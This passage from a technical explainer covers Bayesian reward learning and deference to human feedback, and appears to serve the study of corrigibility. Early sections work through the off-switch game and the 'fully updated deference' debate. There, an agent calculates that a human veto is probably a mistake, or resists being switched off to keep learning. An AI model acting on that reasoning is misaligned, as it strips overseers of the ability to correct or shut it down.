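deferring = p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)ε = p − ε

Deferring is better if p − ε is greater than 2p − 1, which means

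ε < 1 − p

The agent's chance of being wrong is 1 − p, so it should defer only to someone who is wrong less often. The table shows the expected payoffs when the person errs 10% of the time.

| Probability p that the action is good | Act without asking | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

At p = 0.95, the action would still have a 68% chance of being good after a veto, so the agent would conclude that the veto was probably a mistake.

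Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this decision for actions that can have any value. They proved that an agent never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the person might err and the agent's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution, the advantage of deferring over the agent's next best option is

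variance × E[slope] − |mean| × P(override)

An override is a decision against the agent's own best guess. The slope measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises. If the person's decisions are unrelated to the action's value, the slope is zero and deferring can't help. The variance represents the agent's uncertainty. For a perfectly rational person and a mean of 1, the advantage of deferring is 0.083 when the standard deviation is 1 but only 0.004 when it is 0.5.

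Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, not when it was as uncertain as possible. An agent with too much uncertainty asked about everything, and one with too little was hard to correct. Agents also shouldn't always defer to everyone. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

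### How quickly the reason to defer disappears

As the agent learns what to do from a person's feedback, it loses its reason to defer to them. Suppose it starts with p = 0.5, and the person's approvals and vetoes both have an error rate of 0.1. One approval raises p to 0.9, where the agent is indifferent between deferring and acting. A second raises it to 0.988, and the agent should act without permission. The agent reaches this point after two approvals for any error rate between 0 and 0.5.

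Higher stakes delay the change from deferring to acting by only a few approvals. If a bad action reduces reward by 100 instead of 1, the agent should defer until the odds that the action is good reach 900 to 1. Each approval multiplies the odds by 9, so four approvals are enough.

Both calculations assume that a veto is no better informed than an approval and that the person's errors are independent. Someone who sees the action starting to go wrong may know much more than they did when they approved it. If their vetoes were wrong only one time in a thousand, the agent in the first example would still have reason to defer after three approvals, but not after four.

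### Fully updated deference

This result is central to a dispute about assistance games, the broader framework behind the off-switch game. In an assistance game, the agent's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it is initially uncertain about and learns about from human behaviour (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, 2025). Critics argue that such an agent would stop deferring once it had learned all it could, a problem known as fully updated deference.

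The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an agent that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its alarmed programmer reaches for the off switch. The agent could let itself be switched off because the programmer knows better what people want. Or it could resist, find out people's favourite colour, and then carry on with the right paperclips. By the agent's own standards, resisting is better than being switched off. The agent can also foresee that it will learn more later, so it has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain.

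The post includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation MIRI raised the objection. Russell replied that the example works only because the agent's prior gives zero probability to everything people really want. With a broader prior, he argued, the agent would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. People might also object to the agent continuing to observe, for instance if it is blocking a railway line, so it should let them veto that too unless observing is certain to be harmless. Russell added that if the agent learned a very slightly wrong reward function that still gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably be better off than without its help.

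Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule that people currently know how to write down would leave the agent's average reward function far from human values at that point. A perfect rule would produce an agent that did what people want, but not one that would let them correct a mistake in the rule.

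According to the post, the crux is whether the agent can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence will correct. If it can't, the agent stops deferring because it has become more reliable than the person, and a veto would usually be a mistake. An agent with such a model would become just as confident and stop deferring just as soon. The calculations above support Yudkowsky on the narrower point that uncertainty is only a temporary reason to defer. In the forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one participant does not find the objection very compelling but agrees that uncertainty about the reward matters only while there is something left to learn.

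Some researchers have therefore looked for reasons to defer that don't depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of fixed utility functions, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes as ranked in strict order of priority. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for an agent that has no preference between shorter and longer runs, and so would have no reason to prevent a shutdown.

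An agent that always defers accepts mistaken vetoes as well as correct ones. With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, deferring loses 0.05 per action by the agent's own estimate. But if the agent is overconfident and the true probability is only 0.6, deferring gains 0.30. A designer who thinks the chance of that much overconfidence is greater than one in seven should prefer the agent that always defers.

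## What goes wrong when the model of the teacher is false

An agent that explores, asks or defers according to its posterior relies on the likelihood used to compute it. If that likelihood models the teacher incorrectly, the posterior still narrows as answers accumulate, and the agent can become certain of the wrong task.

Suppose an agent controls the lights in a room, and the teacher likes level 5 best. The agent tries level 6, which is close enough that the teacher approves of it 60% of the time. But the agent assumes that people approve of the best level 90% of the time and of every other level 10% of the time. After 50 tries it has 30 approvals and 20 disapprovals. If it started with even odds, it considers level 6 to be 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely to be the best level as not. If level 6 were the best, the agent's model would predict 45 approvals, and if it were not,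 5. Neither prediction fits the answers, but Bayes' rule only compares the two hypotheses with each other, and 30 is closer to 45 than to 5.

If answers are independent, each one changes the log-odds between hypotheses A and B on average by

average shift = Σ P(answer) × ln(P(answer | A) / P(answer | B))

where P(answer) is how often the teacher really gives that answer. In the example, the shift is 0.6 × ln 9 − 0.4 × ln 9 = 0.44 in favour of level 6. A positive shift drives the odds towards A without limit, whether or not A is true.

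If the agent had only counted approvals, it would have updated a uniform prior to Beta(31, 21), whose mean of 0.60 is the correct approval rate. It went wrong when it used the approval rate to infer what the teacher wants.

### Approval of near misses

He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, replaced the sharp line between the best action and all others with a gradual one. If an action is d steps away from the one the teacher prefers, then

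P(approval) = m × exp(−d² / (2w²))

Here m is the chance of approval for the preferred action, and w measures the teacher's tolerance. With m close to 1 and w = 1, the teacher approves an action one step from the preferred one about 61% of the time, and an action two steps away about 14% of the time. The method alternates between estimating the preferred actions and estimating w.

Forty students used the method to set the lighting for reading, watching videos and talking. It needed an average of 6.0 steps per activity, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL, which assumes that only the best action earns approval, apart from the teacher's mistakes. Students who chose the lighting level directly needed 7.9. The method also did better than I-SABL in another experiment, where 40 people trained a virtual dog, and in simulations where approval rates were random except that the best action had the highest.

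In the lighting study, He and colleagues assumed that each student stopped at their favourite light level, and therefore could not detect a student who had settled for a level close to it. The formula also requires a meaningful distance between actions. Light levels have one, but there is no obvious way to define the distance between replies to a question.

### A hundred answers worth nine

Counting goes wrong when answers are correlated. Suppose a teacher labels the same step 100 times in one afternoon and approves 80 times. From a uniform prior, the agent gets Beta(81, 21), with a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.04. But the teacher may have been in a lenient mood all afternoon. If any two answers have a correlation of ρ, given the teacher's long-run approval rate θ, the variance of the observed share of approvals is

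θ(1 − θ) / n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent answers would give θ(1 − θ)/n, so the n correlated answers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, this is 100/10.9, or about 9. Keeping the share of approvals at 80% gives roughly 7.3 approvals and 1.8 disapprovals. The posterior is then Beta(8.3, 2.8), with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12, three times the naive figure.

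More labels from the same afternoon hardly help. As n grows, the equivalent number of independent labels approaches 1/ρ, so even a million labels would be equivalent to no more than ten independent ones. They give a very precise estimate of that afternoon's approval rate but don't show how far it was from the long-run rate. Ten labels on each of ten afternoons would be equivalent to about 53 independent ones, if the afternoons are independent of each other.

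Feedback that arrives as a continuous stream makes this problem worse. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that updated its beliefs about rewards from the facial expressions of people watching it drive a simulated taxi. By the end of 7 of 10 sessions, it gave the highest probability to rewards that lead to the best behaviour. A camera records a single smile in dozens of frames, and an agent that treated each frame as a separate answer would count the smile dozens of times.

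### Overestimated rationality

When learning from comparisons, an agent that sets the rationality coefficient κ too high gives too much weight to the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher picks a route that is worse by 2 points under the true reward function but better by 2 points under a rival one. The choice multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by e^(2κ), which is about 7 if the agent assumes κ = 1 and about 22,000 if it assumes κ = 5.

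Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed κ rises. They recommend underestimating κ when in doubt. They argue partly that with an error-free teacher, the true reward function has the highest likelihood for any assumed κ. This does not hold in general, because another reward function that scores the chosen option higher by a wider margin gives that choice a higher likelihood. The evidence that underestimation is safer therefore comes mainly from their simulations.

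Those simulations used small grids with 1,000 candidate reward functions. Before learning an unknown reward, the agent estimated κ from 20 pieces of feedback about four known rewards. When the simulated teacher was very noisy, using the estimate worked much better than assuming κ = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true value. Underestimating κ did less harm than overestimating it.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparisons. Estimating κ improved learning from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The benefit was particularly large when the agent could choose which kind of feedback to request, because the agent also uses κ to predict how informative each kind will be.

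Advise learned faster in one test when it overestimated the teacher's accuracy. This is only a partial exception, because Advise also received rewards from the game that could correct its mistakes.

A single coefficient, κ, can't represent every bias. Estimating κ helped with short-sighted simulated teachers, but not with those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For the optimistic teachers, the best-fitting κ varied with the reward function, so a value learned on one task did not transfer well to the next.

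### Teachers who choose informative examples

A person demonstrating a task may be trying to do it well or trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is simply walking to the goal uses grass and pavement equally often, while someone who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. If grass is off limits, both take the pavement.

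Suppose the person takes the pavement, and the robot started with even odds that the grass is off limits. A robot that assumes the person is just walking now puts that probability at 2/3, while one that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain. If the grass is fine to walk on and the person is just walking, half of such walks will leave the second robot wrongly certain that the grass is off limits.

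Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry is general. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff the two share. Then

U(teaching, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaching, expects ordinary) ≥ U(ordinary, expects ordinary) ≥ U(ordinary, expects teaching)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds best to the kind of person it expects. The middle one holds because someone who adapts their behaviour to teach a robot does at least as well with that robot as someone who doesn't. Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is therefore never better than the opposite mistake.

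A further test used demonstrations from 60 people on grids where tiles of three colours could each be safe or dangerous. The robot that expected ordinary behaviour inferred the rewards more accurately even from people who knew they were teaching, although for that group the difference was not statistically significant. The model of teaching described behaviour better than the ordinary model for only 70% of that group. In a simulation of this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance.

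A more accurate model of people does not always solve the problem, because the model that best predicts their answers may be worse for learning what they want. Suppose task 1 can produce the answers x and y, and task 2 can produce y and z. An answer of x reveals task 1 and an answer of z reveals task 2, however often the model expects them, so only its predictions for y affect which task the agent infers. In Milli and Dragan's example with nine observations, one model makes the observed answers four times as probable as another does, but it gives the correct tasks a joint probability of only 0.125, while the other gives them 0.148.

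### Expertise that varies by topic

Assuming a single error rate per teacher can also mislead the agent. Suppose a teacher is right 95% of the time about cooking and 55% of the time about medicine, and answers equally many questions on each. An agent that estimates one overall accuracy gets 75%, so each answer shifts its log-odds by ln 3, or 1.10. The correct shifts are 2.94 for cooking and 0.20 for medicine, so the agent gives the medical answers more than five times the correct weight.

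In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated four teachers whose κ was high in one region of a task and low elsewhere. They trained agents with PEBBLE, a method that learns a reward model from comparisons. On a walking task, the average final reward was 259 when the agent picked teachers at random and 890 when it always asked the one with the highest κ for that question. On a pole-balancing task, the averages were 396 and 756, though results varied widely between the five runs.

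These gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a real agent could achieve, because the program that chose the teachers knew their true κ for every question. Some comparisons also fell outside everyone's expertise, for example when the two options belonged to different specialists' fields. Choosing pairs of similar behaviours raised the reward to 950 on the walking task but lowered it to 580 on the pole task, possibly because similar pairs were often uninformative.

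### Judgments based on false beliefs about the agent

Sometimes the teacher's judgment is sound, but the teacher is mistaken about what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from that angle the hand seemed to be holding it. An agent that assumes the viewers approved of what the hand actually did learns that hovering in front of the ball is good. If the agent knew what the viewers believed, it could credit the approval to grasping instead.

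In Lang and Forré's model, the feedback is

feedback = Σ (believed strength of a feature) × (value of that feature)

Suppose the features are "hand near the ball" and "ball grasped", and viewers of the front camera always believe that both are present or that neither is. Their feedback then reveals only the sum of the two values. A side view that shows the hand near the ball but not holding it would separate the two values. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the teacher's beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The paper is theoretical, and its proposal to approximate people's beliefs with large AI models still needs testing.

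People also have beliefs about what an agent will be able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if a person prefers it for that reason, an imperfect driver trained on that preference may go over the edge.

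The simulation used a 7 × 7 grid with cliffs, where the agent sometimes moved at random and the simulated teacher assumed a certain level of randomness. When half the agent's moves were random, it scored −7.4 if the teacher knew this and −8.5 if the teacher assumed perfect control. When a tenth were random, it scored 1.5 if the teacher knew this and 3.1 if the teacher assumed perfect control. An accurate belief gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested.

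Dandekar and colleagues showed one group of people a video of a self-driving car driving well and another group a video of it crashing. Both groups then compared the same pairs of clips, choosing between a faster and a more cautious drive. The group that saw the crash preferred the cautious drive more often. The effect was small, each group had 46 people, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

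### When the true task is not on the list

If the agent gives a task a prior probability of zero, no feedback can raise that probability. Suppose the teacher wants the agent to reach the top right corner of the grid without crossing a wet patch, but the agent considers only the 25 goals, none of which involves wet patches. The agent makes five different moves four times each. Three of the moves avoid the patch, and the teacher judges them as the corner goal predicts. The other two lead towards the corner but cross the patch, and the teacher says "wrong" every time. The corner still fits the feedback better than any other goal, although 8 of the 20 answers contradict it.

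The agent could include a "none of these" hypothesis. This hypothesis needs its own likelihood, and the simplest one treats every answer as a coin flip. In the table, this hypothesis starts with a probability of 1% and the corner goal with 99%.

| Teacher's error rate if the goal is the corner | Likelihood under "none of these" | Odds from the 20 answers for "none of these" | Final probability of "none of these" |
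|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | Coin flips | 338 to 1 | 77% |
| Unknown, Beta(1, 4) | Coin flips | 2.8 to 1 | 3% |
| Unknown, Beta(1, 4) | A separate approval rate for each move, Beta(1, 1) | 941 to 1 | 90% |

Learning the error rate almost hides the missing task. In the second row, the agent concludes that the goal is the corner and that the teacher is wrong about 36% of the time. In the third row, the agent detects the problem because it keeps separate counts for each move. Random mistakes would be scattered over all five moves, but the apparent mistakes are concentrated on two, where the teacher is perfectly consistent.

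Even then, the agent has learned only that its list is inadequate. It doesn't know that a wet patch is the reason, so it should ask or wait for a designer to extend the list. The same 20 answers could also come from a teacher who wants the agent to reach the corner by the shortest route but consistently misjudges two moves.

### Goals and biases

More data does not remove that ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The paper assumes that the agent already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any reward function, some planner would produce that person's behaviour from it.

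On the grid, at least four explanations fit the teacher's answers perfectly:

- The teacher wants the corner without the wet patch and answers accurately.
- The teacher wants the exact opposite and gets every answer backwards, like the inverted teacher discussed earlier.
- The teacher wants nothing and presses the buttons in this pattern out of habit.
- The teacher wants only to press these particular buttons at these particular moments, and succeeds every time.

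When hypotheses fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis. Every pair of planner and reward function determines the behaviour in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The third and fourth explanations add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify goals and biases separately. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds only a few symbols, so simplicity can't rule out the second explanation either.

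The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to make the realistic account the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds for any reasonable language, but there is no accepted definition of "reasonable".

Designers can rule out the inverted teacher and the one who wants nothing by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. People make the same assumption about each other every day. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions work, but argue that the designer has to supply them, because a system can't learn them from observation alone. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

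Bayesian reward learning always includes assumptions about the teacher. A Beta(1, 4) prior, for example, assumes that people are more often right than wrong. The result is therefore not a reason to abandon the method, but it does mean that some of these assumptions can never be checked against the teacher's answers, because asking "did you really mean that?" only produces another answer to interpret.

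### Remedies and their limits

Learning κ or the error rate corrects for teachers who are noisier than expected. Ghosal and colleagues' method requires people to pursue an assigned goal, and they may behave differently when the goal is their own. One can instead estimate κ and the reward together, but then the estimate of κ may also reflect errors that have other causes, as the error rate did with the wet patch.

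A hierarchical prior handles reliability that varies by teacher and topic. Each teacher has a separate error rate for each topic, and the agent learns from all the teachers what rates are typical. If typical rates for medicine follow Beta(2, 18), a new teacher who makes three mistakes in five answers has a posterior of Beta(5, 20), with a mean error rate of 0.2 instead of the raw 0.6. The agent can use this prior to detect teachers who differ from the rest, but not mistakes that all the teachers share. If everyone watching the front camera wrongly believes the robot has grasped the ball, their agreement makes them look reliable.

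Discounting repeated answers corrects for correlation, but the agent has to know ρ. It can't estimate ρ from a single afternoon, because it has no other afternoon to compare it with. Ten afternoons with ten labels each are barely enough. With an approval rate of 0.8, the share of approvals per afternoon would have a standard deviation of 0.13 if the answers were independent and 0.17 if ρ were 0.1, and an estimate of that standard deviation from ten afternoons can easily be off by a quarter. Letting old counts decay, as described earlier, is meant for teachers who change their minds, not for correlation.

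A more general method is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power t between 0 and 1.

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^t

For a beta distribution, tempering adds t instead of 1 for each answer. With t = 0.092, the 100 correlated labels give the corrected posterior above. Tempering makes an agent less confident whatever is wrong with its model, but a fixed t doesn't change which hypothesis ends up most probable. In the lighting example with t = 0.1, the odds in favour of level 6 are 9 to 1 after 50 answers, instead of 3.5 billion to 1. After 500 answers with the same share of approvals, they reach 3.5 billion to 1.

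In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) model each annotator's κ as a weighted sum of traits such as age, education and familiarity with chatbots, and learn the weights together with the reward. Their confidence intervals for the reward are wider because they include the uncertainty from estimating κ. In simulations where the data followed this model, the 95% intervals contained the true reward 92% to 95% of the time.

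They applied the method to 42,306 comparisons based on ratings from 1,500 people. From several chatbot replies, they picked the one with the highest lower bound on its reward instead of the highest estimate. A separate reward model scored the results higher in 17 of 20 tests, but by about 3% at most. Their intervals for the difference between two replies are less reliable, because they treat the errors in the two estimates as independent. Both estimates use the same learned weights, so for similar replies the errors largely cancel and the intervals are too wide.

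The method also assumes that all comparisons are independent, although each person contributed about 28 on average. It puts the effect of being aged 35 to 44 on κ between 0.183 and 0.192, a very narrow interval for a sample of 1,500 people. If answers from the same person had a correlation of just 0.1 with each other, the 42,306 comparisons would carry about as much information as 11,000 independent ones, and intervals like this should be nearly twice as wide.
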